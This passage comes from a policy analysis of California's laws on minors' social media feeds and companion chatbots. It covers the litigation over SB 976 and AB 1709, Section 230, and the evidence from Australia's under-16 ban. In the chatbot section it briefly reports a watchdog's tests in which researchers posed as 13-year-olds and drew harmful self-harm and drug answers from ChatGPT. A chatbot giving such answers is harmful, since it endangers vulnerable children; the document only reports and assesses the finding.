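The companies replied that their employees design these systems and choose their goals. In Davila's view, an employee who sets an algorithm to maximise engagement has expressed nothing about the posts it selects. If a girl's feed fills up with cat videos, that is because the algorithm predicted she would watch them, not because anyone at the company decided that cats were good or that these videos were especially funny.

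The companies also argued that personalisation can't be separated from content moderation, which *Moody* protects. Davila disagreed, finding that their systems first remove or demote posts that break the platform's written standards, such as those on hate speech, and then rank what is left using data about the user. The standards express moral judgments, and SB 976 doesn't interfere with them. He pointed out that a platform may condemn posts encouraging self-harm in its standards while its recommendation system promotes them.

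He distinguished the older cases the companies relied on in the same way. In those cases, Florida had required a newspaper to print political candidates' replies to criticism, and Massachusetts had tried to make parade organisers include a group whose message they rejected. SB 976 doesn't make a platform carry any message or stop it from excluding one.

Finally, the companies argued that the law violated minors' right to receive information. They said a search of YouTube's 20 billion videos might not find what a user would have wanted. Davila answered that minors could still search for anything on the platform. This answer is weaker than the others, because a 15-year-old can't search for a kind of music she has never heard of.

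This reasoning did not depend on parental consent. Because Davila found no expression to protect, he didn't need to decide whether SB 976 would pass strict or intermediate scrutiny.

EPIC (2026), which had filed a brief supporting the state, called the order a major blow to the companies' arguments. But it is a preliminary ruling, and Davila wrote that further evidence could change the result. An appeals court could also disagree on two points:

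- The *Moody* footnote covers algorithms that respond "solely" to users' behaviour, without regard to content standards. Meta argued that its feeds do apply such standards. Davila replied that one expressive ingredient doesn't make the whole feed expressive, a question *Moody* didn't settle.
- Davila agreed with Bonta that the feeds are "dumb pipes" for other people's speech. That phrase comes from Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Moody*, and the majority was more willing to see Facebook's and YouTube's feeds as the companies' expression.

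The newspaper comparison is also harder to dismiss than Davila suggested, since an editor who runs more football stories because readers like football is still editing. A better reply to the comparison is that the editor reads the stories and can refuse one, whereas the companies' algorithms rank posts by predicting what each user will do.

### The appeal

The companies appealed and asked Davila to block the feed rules in the meantime. Meta said the rules would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Bonta replied that the law served the state's "paramount interest" in children's health and wellbeing, as quoted in MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions* (2026).

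Later in August, Davila refused to pause the law during the appeal. He wrote that the companies hadn't shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In free speech cases, irreparable harm usually follows from a likely First Amendment violation, and he had not found one. He had allowed a pause in the first case, but the Ninth Circuit had since ruled on SB 976, and he had examined the companies' own algorithms.

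The Ninth Circuit doesn't appear to have decided the appeal as of early December. If it agrees with Davila, judges in San Jose and Los Angeles will have to follow its reasoning in the AB 1709 cases. It could instead decide that some of the feeds are expressive, and then either test the law or send the case back to Davila to do so.

### Does the August reasoning save AB 1709?

Judge Davila's order mostly supports the feed ban, as long as it survives the appeal. AB 1709 uses SB 976's definition of an addictive feed, and if a personalised feed isn't the company's speech, the company has no First Amendment right to show it to a 15-year-old, whether or not her parents agree. But the order doesn't bind other judges, including the one who hears TikTok's case.

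If the Ninth Circuit decides that feeds are speech, California's biggest problem will be that AB 1709 has no parental-consent option. Parents who think recommendations help their 15-year-old learn the violin can't turn them on. Nelson noted that SB 976, by contrast, lets families opt out if they don't share the state's worries about internet addiction. He also called the state's approach "relatively nuanced" when he upheld the private-account setting, which a parent can change to public.

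The companies could then argue that California had a less restrictive alternative in SB 976. That argument would probably defeat AB 1709 under strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy because the state needn't choose the least restrictive rule that might work. Bonta could argue that many parents agree to a feed without understanding it, or because their child keeps asking, but he would need evidence.

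Bonta may use Google's change of position against it. In 2025 Google objected to a law that required minors to get a parent's permission, and now it objects to one that doesn't let parents give permission. The two objections are consistent, since both laws restrict minors, but they suggest that Google wouldn't accept any version of the feed rule.

AB 1709 differs from SB 976 in other ways that could matter in court.

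| What is new in AB 1709 | What a company might argue | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bans autoplay | The platform's choice of the next video is editorial | The ban applies whatever the video is about |
| Describes addictive features as "psychologically exploitative" | The law is too vague to follow | It names feeds and autoplay, so companies know what to switch off |
| Lets the Attorney General add features | Companies can't know what the law will cover | A company can challenge a new rule when there is one |
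| Requires platforms to delete under-16s' accounts if they don't offer plain ones | Minors lose their right to speak and to read others' posts | The platform can avoid this by offering plain accounts |

The vagueness argument is stronger against AB 1709 than it was against SB 976. The Ninth Circuit upheld the term "addictive feed" partly because its definition didn't rely on the word "addictive" or any pejorative synonym. AB 1709's definition of an addictive feature does use such language. Even so, a judge is unlikely to find that a company can't tell whether it has a personalised feed.

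The possible loss of minors' accounts is a more serious problem. Davila could say that SB 976 left minors free to search because they kept their accounts. If most platforms responded to AB 1709 by deleting minors' accounts, minors would lose far more than recommendations, and a court might hold the law responsible for a result that legislators could foresee. The law's finding about "a minimum age requirement" would then hurt California's defense, as EPIC had warned. If Instagram and YouTube offer decent plain accounts in January, the argument against the law will be much weaker.

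Courts have already rejected some of the companies' arguments against SB 976. NetChoice argued that the law's exemption for shopping and review sites, which AB 1709 shares, favoured some topics over others and so made the whole law content-based. The Ninth Circuit called it a close question but ruled for the state. Both laws also partly address Google's concern about safe experiences for younger users, because they let platforms use a signal that the user is a minor. YouTube can therefore leave violent videos out of the feed it shows to all minors.

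### The Section 230 argument

Section 230 may be the companies' better argument because it doesn't depend on whether a feed is expressive, and Davila didn't address it in August. The statute prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides state laws that conflict with that protection.

The companies can argue that publishers choose and arrange other people's material, so a law that penalises companies for how they arrange users' videos treats them as publishers. They can cite a 2019 Ninth Circuit ruling that Section 230 protected a website whose algorithms had recommended groups to a man who later died from drugs he bought through the site. The court described the recommendations as tools for communicating other users' content.

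California can reply that AB 1709 regulates the use of a child's data and that platforms can comply without checking the content of any video. The same court accepted a similar argument in another case that year. It let Santa Monica forbid home-rental sites from processing bookings for unlicensed properties, because the rule didn't require the sites to monitor or remove listings.

Each side's First Amendment argument makes its Section 230 argument harder to defend. If feeds are "dumb pipes" for other people's posts, as Bonta argued in the SB 976 case, the posts look very much like information provided by someone else, which is what Section 230 covers. But Section 230 might not cover feeds if they are Meta's own speech. An appeals court in Philadelphia used that reasoning in 2024 to let a mother sue TikTok, which had recommended a choking challenge video to her 10-year-old daughter. Still,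 the companies can make both arguments and need to win on only one.

### The design code

The Ninth Circuit has ruled twice on the 2022 design code. In 2024 it kept a block on the code's impact assessments, which required companies to give opinions on whether children might encounter harmful material and then reduce that risk. A district judge blocked the entire code in March 2025, and the Ninth Circuit lifted part of that order a year later.

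The decision narrowed the block but didn't end the case or declare the surviving rules constitutional for every company. Still, it is a good sign for AB 2246, which keeps much of the old code.

A company could still challenge AB 2246's duty to prevent severe psychological harm, because the duty might require it to judge which videos would distress a child. That argument would be weaker than it was against the old code, since AB 2246 doesn't make companies police what users post. No one appears to have sued over the new code yet.

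### Is what a chatbot says protected speech?

No appeals court has settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer go ahead. She said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In a 2025 opinion, Nelson described AI as "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

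The case for First Amendment protection is that a chatbot produces words people have a right to read, and its maker shapes those words through training and written rules. The case against is that no person chooses a particular reply or knows what it will be. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett worried that relying on AI could weaken the link between human judgment and what a platform does.

Davila's August reasoning could hurt California here. He held that feeds were unprotected because nobody at the company had made a judgment about their content, and he contrasted them with written standards that express moral views. OpenAI's published rules for users under 18 are much closer to those standards than to a feed's prediction of what a user will watch. A company could argue that what its chatbot says about romance or self-harm reflects its own editorial decisions, and that SB 1119 is an attempt to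 change them.

If output is speech, the parts of SB 1119 would face very different tests.

| Part of SB 1119 | How a court might treat it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measures against 14 kinds of behaviour | Mostly content-based, because they depend on what the chatbot says | Highest |
| Risk assessments and published safety policies | Speech that the state requires from companies, like the old design code's assessments | Moderate |
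| Time limits and settings for memory and notifications | Design rules that apply whatever the topic | Lower |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | A factual disclosure, for which courts usually apply a lenient test | Low |

The restrictions on some of the 14 behaviours would be easy to defend. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity or child sexual abuse material, and a court would see a strong reason to stop a product from encouraging a child's suicide. The measures against flattery and emotional reliance would be harder to defend, because a state couldn't normally fine a novelist for writing a character who tells young readers that she understands them.

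The risk assessments are easier for California to defend than the old code's because a chatbot company would assess its own product, while the old code made companies give opinions about material written by others. Section 230 is also unlikely to help a chatbot company much, because the company's own system composes most of the replies.

SB 1119 may also avoid an early lawsuit because OpenAI supported it and several competitors joined the negotiations. A trade group or a small companion app company could still sue. Most duties don't start until July 2027, and the rules for the fallback age check aren't final, so a judge might find some claims premature, as the Ninth Circuit did with SB 976's age checks. The default settings would be easier to challenge early because they apply the same way to every company that serves children.

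### AB 2 will probably reach the courts case by case

Companies may not be able to challenge AB 2 in advance. They usually stop a state law by suing the official who enforces it, as they did with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. But under AB 2, injured children sue for damages, and in a 2021 abortion case from Texas the Supreme Court made it very hard to block a law that only private people enforce. A platform would therefore probably have to wait until a family sued, then argue in its defence that the law was invalid.

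Section 230 would be the main defence, but a recent ruling makes it harder to use. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that companies can't appeal a loss on Section 230 until the trial court case ends, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The judges didn't decide whether Section 230 protected Meta's design choices. They also refused to delay the states' trial against Meta, which was due to start that week, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). Meta settled as the trial began.

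In federal court, a company that loses on Section 230 in an AB 2 case will have to go to trial or settle before an appeals court considers the question. State courts have their own rules on early appeals. The ruling matters less for AB 1709, because a company can appeal immediately if a judge refuses to block a law.

A company could also argue that AB 2 violates the First Amendment by singling out social media. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument when NetChoice made it against SB 976, because SB 976 applies to any site with a personalised feed, not just social networks. That reasoning doesn't protect AB 2, which covers only social media. But the court also said that singling out certain speakers is a problem only if it reflects a preference about content. Liability under AB 2 depends on whether a company was careless, regardless of what its users were discussing.

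The size of the awards may be easier to challenge. A child with $100,000 in losses could receive as much as $1 million, and the company could argue that a tenfold award for carelessness is grossly excessive. A judge who agreed would probably reduce that award, and other families could still sue under the law.

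## Is there evidence that rules like these protect children?

There is little evidence so far that rules like these protect children. The best comes from Australia, where a ban on social media accounts for under-16s cut the share of children with accounts by about a fifth in three months and left their wellbeing unchanged. Nobody appears to have tested a ban on feeds and autoplay like AB 1709's. There is even less evidence on time limits and parental alerts for companion chatbots than on social media restrictions.

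### Australia's account ban

Since 10 December 2025, large platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children can still watch whatever a platform shows without a login, and neither they nor their parents face a penalty.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator and academic partners, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban until March and April 2026.

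| | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (share of those who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

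Of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the ban but not after it. Ten of those 13 still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and the other three stopped using restricted platforms. Another five had no account before the ban and got one despite it.

Sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing didn't change. About 65% of the children said the ban had no effect on them, 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. Before it began, 44% had expected a negative effect.

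The survey had no comparison group, and the first round extended into the Australian summer holidays. eSafety suspects that the holiday timing explains why children reported doing more homework in the second round. It might also explain some of the increase in messaging, since children have more to arrange with classmates when they are in school.

In April 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told California legislators that Australia's ban had ended 4.7 million accounts held by 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. The 2.5 million figure can't be right, because Australia has only about that many children of those ages, and just over half of the 10- to 15-year-olds in the survey had an account. The 4.7 million figure covers accounts that platforms "removed or restricted" by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social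 media age ban*, and platforms had blocked 300,000 more by March. One child can have several accounts, including some abandoned years ago, so the total is a poor measure of how many children left.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to separate the ban's effect from other changes over the summer. They surveyed 408 adolescents before and after the ban began, then compared those just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be similar except that the ban applies only to the younger one, so a sudden gap in social media use at age 16 would suggest that the ban caused it.

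They found no clear gap. They estimated a difference of 5 percentage points in daily use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the data are compatible with a large effect either way. The comparison included only 49 adolescents below the age cutoff and 38 above it. This result doesn't show that the ban failed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, concluded from this and other Australian research that "a simple ban is ineffective", which is more than this study can support.

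The simpler before-and-after figures do give slight evidence of an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, so the gap between the groups grew from 2 percentage points to 20. But the older group had fewer than 100 people, and the study recruited volunteers, partly through social media advertisements.

### Why so many children stayed

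Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, which was the most common reason. Only 7% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and 11% had help from a parent. eSafety concluded that it was too early to judge the policy because platforms hadn't yet created the conditions for it to work. That is a reasonable reading, though eSafety is also the agency that enforces the law.

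Peers also affect whether teenagers obey a ban. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban four months after it started, and about 5% after six months. Teenagers said that two out of three of their peers would have to obey before they would, and they saw those who obeyed as less popular. *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a University of Chicago summary of the research, contrasts this with smoking, which well-connected young adults tended to give up together.

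This problem should be smaller in California. A 15-year-old who obeys AB 1709 can still use the same app as her friends and message them, so she gives up much less than an Australian who closes her account. But she still has a reason to claim to be 16, because the ordinary feed is more fun.

The Australian ban may also work better on children who have never had an account. A 13-year-old girl interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how children get round age checks, said that "if you didn't have it, you wouldn't really care". The share of children who think everyone their age uses social media has fallen, which is consistent with that idea, but confirming it would take years. eSafety plans to follow its sample until late 2027.

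Enforcement has also changed since the survey. In March the regulator flagged five platforms and took what it called "an enforcement stance", according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. By August the platforms were urging caution about the early data, and tougher powers were under consideration, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data* (2026). In late October the news was still reporting the three-month results, and hearings on legal challenges to the ban were due in November, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

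### Switching off the feed

The largest experiment on ranked feeds involved only adults. In late 2020, Meta and a team of academics led by Andrew Guess gave consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months, and those users spent much less time on both apps. The researchers mainly studied political attitudes, which hardly changed, so the experiment is weak evidence about mood and no evidence about 14-year-olds. It does suggest that AB 1709 could reduce the time teenagers spend on an app even if they keep their accounts.

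Meta has also run its own experiments. The Assembly committee quoted a letter supporting AB 1709 in which Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who campaigns for age limits, and Ravi Iyer described two of them. In Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. In Project Daisy, hiding public "like" counts reduced negative social comparison among teenagers.

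Project Mercury tested leaving the apps altogether, which AB 1709 doesn't require. Project Daisy tested a design change on minors, but AB 1709 doesn't require that change either. Its results support SB 976's rule on like counts, which California can't currently enforce.

Haidt and Iyer also cited a randomised trial from 2025, in which people who cut their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks had less depression and anxiety and fewer sleep problems. SB 976's default limit of an hour a day is looser, because it covers only the addictive feed.

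There seems to be no comparable experiment on autoplay with teenagers. The ban on autoplay may have less effect on a short-video app than on a service with hour-long programmes, because swiping to the next video takes so little effort.

Evidence from China supports California's choice not to let teenagers decide whether to use the restriction. Chinese short-video apps offer a restricted Youth Mode. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the apps Douyin and Kwai, surveyed 683 teenagers and found that only 41.5% of those aged 12 or 13 used the mode, and 30.6% of those aged 16 or 17.

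### How often age checks fail

An Australian survey gives a rough idea of how age checks work outside the laboratory, though it relies on what children said rather than on measured error rates. In the June 2026 survey, by the research company Pureprofile, only 31% of children said they had ever had a face scan to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). That means about 15% of all the children surveyed said they had passed a scan as over 16.

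The children in the two academic and official surveys described several ways to get around the checks. The percentages have different bases, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| The account already gave an age of 16 or over | 37% | Children who kept an account (eSafety) |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18% | The same |
| Make-up, someone else's ID or a similar trick | 12% | The same |
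| A new account after the platform closed the old one | 9% | The same |
| A "fake" account | 15–19% | Under-16s (Barnes and colleagues) |
| Someone else's account | 9–29% | The same |

A typed age was the biggest weakness after platforms' failure to ask, and California's system also starts with a typed age. But in California a parent is supposed to enter it once, on the phone, instead of the child entering it in every app. That could help a good deal if Californian parents resemble Australian parents, few of whom helped their children evade the ban and about two-thirds of whom supported it. It won't help if someone enters a false age on the phone or the child borrows someone else's phone or account.

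*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) sets two tests for age assurance systems: they should block forbidden access or at least make it substantially harder, and their side effects shouldn't be disproportionate. Australia's checks were failing the first test in early 2026. California's phone signal does better than identity documents on the second test, but nobody yet knows how well it will restrict access.

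### Chatbots

In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion and about half used one regularly. A third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or role-play. The group campaigns for chatbot laws, but its figures also allow a less alarming reading, because many of these teenagers were curious or wanted entertainment.

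The evidence that chatbots can respond badly to a child is stronger than the evidence that any particular rule prevents it. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published tests in which its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then put the same 60 prompts to the underlying model repeatedly and judged 53% of 1,200 answers harmful. The researchers were trying to get harmful answers, so 53% isn't the rate an ordinary teenager would encounter. OpenAI has since replaced its models and launched ChatGPT for Teens, so the result helps explain why legislators acted but is a weaker guide to what a child would see today.

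SB 1119's main tools are largely untested on children:

- Time limits have some indirect support. In a four-week experiment with 981 adults in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.
- Break reminders, which California required in 2026 and is about to drop, have no published trial with minors behind them that would show whether a child who sees one stops.
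- Parental alerts could save a life in an individual case. They could also teach a teenager not to mention suicide to a chatbot that might tell her parents. No study appears to have measured either effect.

So far there is no sign that Australia's social media ban has led teenagers to turn to chatbots, as some worry they will if they lose their feeds under AB 1709. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots. In a survey by Barnes and colleagues, more adolescents said they had cut their time with AI companions since the ban than had increased it. Those answers included 16-year-olds, whom the ban doesn't cover, so the ban probably wasn't the cause.

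### Does social media cause the harm?

The case for AB 1709 depends on both whether it reduces teenagers' social media use and whether social media is making them unhappy. If social media isn't the cause, using it less won't make them much happier.

Both sides accept that American teenagers' mental health got worse. By 2021 their rate of depression was roughly 150% higher than in 2010, and hospital admissions for self-harm among girls aged 10 to 14 had about tripled by 2020, according to figures that the Assembly committee took from Haidt's work. Haidt blames smartphones and social media. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, says the data show at most a correlation and points to other causes, such as violence, economic hardship and the opioid epidemic. The committee sided with Haidt, mainly because similar increases appeared in several countries at about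 the time teenagers got smartphones, and because girls suffered more than boys. Some of Odgers's explanations apply mainly to the United States and so don't easily explain the increases elsewhere, but the timing that the committee relied on is also only a correlation.

Probably the strongest study supporting Haidt covers Facebook's early years. The site reached American universities at different times, so economists could compare students who already had it with similar students who didn't. They linked its arrival to a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in anxiety. Students didn't choose when Facebook came to their campus, so it is hard to attribute these increases to unhappy students using it more. However, these were university students, not children, and Facebook had no personalised news feed until late 2006. The study is good evidence that social media can do harm, but it offers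 little support for the claim that the feed causes that harm.

In a January 2026 study that followed more than 100,000 Australian adolescents over three years, however, moderate users of social media had better wellbeing than both heavy users and non-users. For boys in late adolescence, using none was linked to more risk than heavy use. The study was observational, so it can't establish that avoiding social media caused the lower wellbeing. A teenager with few friends may have little reason to use social media, in which case loneliness would explain both the non-use and the low wellbeing.

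The two studies don't contradict each other. Much of the wider argument is about how to interpret small correlations. Amy Orben, whose 2019 paper compared the risk of screen use to that of eating potatoes, later put the correlation between social media use and lower wellbeing at 0.10 to 0.15. Squaring those figures shows that about 1% to 2% of the differences in wellbeing are associated with social media use. The committee replied that the correlation between lead exposure and children's IQ is 0.11, and governments acted on lead. That comparison shows that a small correlation can matter, but it doesn't show that social media use causes lower wellbeing.

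An average can also hide a large effect on a few teenagers. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) reviews the research and rejects a simple screen-time model. It argues that risk depends more on how vulnerable a teenager is and what content they see, including content that algorithms amplify. If so, removing the personalised feed makes more sense than limiting hours of use.

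Experiments disagree partly because of how long they last. Haidt counts 19 of 24 experimental or similar studies as showing significant harm. But among studies that reduced people's social media use for a week or less, only one in seven found better mental health. He takes this as a sign that quitting suddenly feels bad at first. A sceptic could answer that longer trials give people more time to work out what the researchers hope to hear. Counting studies also gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, noted that broad reviews had found only small associations.

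Two Australian studies suggest that the age at which children use social media matters. A cohort study found the greatest risk in early adolescence, according to Science Deadline's *How social media was impacting the mental health of young Aussies*. Another team surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 just before the country's ban. The age at which they had first used social media, 11 on average, seemed to matter more for their mental health than whether they had an account, as The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health* reported. Children with problems may start earlier, so this doesn't prove that an early start does harm. If it does, Australia's ban would address that harm more directly than California's AB 1709, which changes what a child sees after she joins but doesn't delay her joining.

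Heavy social media use likely harms some teenagers, probably more girls than boys, but social media is unlikely to explain most of the rise in depression. This evidence is enough to justify trying a moderate rule and measuring the result, but not promising parents that their children will feel better.

### What children and adults could lose

Critics worry most about teenagers who find support online that they can't get at home. Researchers at Australian Catholic University found that social media especially benefited LGBTQI+ young people and those who used it to keep up cultural ties, according to The Educator's *Research challenges narrative behind under-16 social media ban*. Bethany Teachman, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, said that "simply taking away social media" doesn't deal with loneliness, and that a total ban misses chances to teach good habits.

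The Australian survey can't show whether this happened. It included only about a dozen trans and gender-diverse children, and eSafety has put off comparisons between most other groups until it has larger samples. Some of the 20% of children who reported a negative effect found it harder to communicate or felt less connected.

AB 1709 restricts children less than Australia's ban does, as long as platforms offer plain accounts. A gay 14-year-old in a small town could still search for a support group, but the platform would no longer recommend one he hadn't heard of.

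The fall in parents' awareness is a drawback that fewer people predicted. A child who uses an app secretly is less likely to ask for help when a stranger threatens her. Some parents may simply have assumed the ban had worked. AB 1709 should lead to less secrecy, since a child has no reason to hide an account she is allowed to have.

The burden on adults is the least measured effect of these rules. Both Australian studies surveyed children, and one also surveyed parents about their children, but neither measured how many adults had to scan their faces or show identity documents to keep their accounts.

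### What California could find out

California could learn more than Australia has, but its laws don't require companies to collect the most useful figures. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* proposed judging the Australian ban by the number of accounts, hours on social media, total screen time, time outside the home and mental health. The number of accounts would be useless for judging AB 1709, which allows them. The other four measures would work if somebody recorded them both before and after 1 January 2027. Australia surveyed more than 4,000 children before its ban began, but AB 1709 doesn't appear to require anything similar.

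| Source | What it could show | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report of the e-Safety Advisory Commission | How well age checks work, and which groups of teenagers lose most | Anything that companies don't choose to share, since the commission is only advisory |
| Companies' reports on age checks, under the draft SB 976 rules | Error rates at 18 | Error rates at 16, unless the Attorney General asks for them |
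| Companies' tests of chatbot controls with families, due by 2028 | Whether parents can find and use the settings | Whether the settings help the child |
| Chatbot audits, the first due by 2029 | Whether companies have followed their own policies | Whether children come to less harm |
| The Attorney General's complaints system, from 2028 | New kinds of harm | How common they are |

Platforms hold the best data. California has roughly half a million 15-year-olds, and from January each of them will be able to get a personalised feed on their 16th birthday if a parent consents. A platform could compare how long and how late at night teenagers use its app in the months before and after that birthday. Barnes and colleagues tried to make this comparison with 87 people. Data on hundreds of thousands would give a precise answer about time and sleep, and a survey of a few thousand of the same teenagers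 could add their mood.

No California law requires platforms to do this or publish the results, and SB 976's less demanding reporting rule is blocked. The Attorney General could still ask for such figures in a settlement or demand them as evidence in a case under AB 1709.
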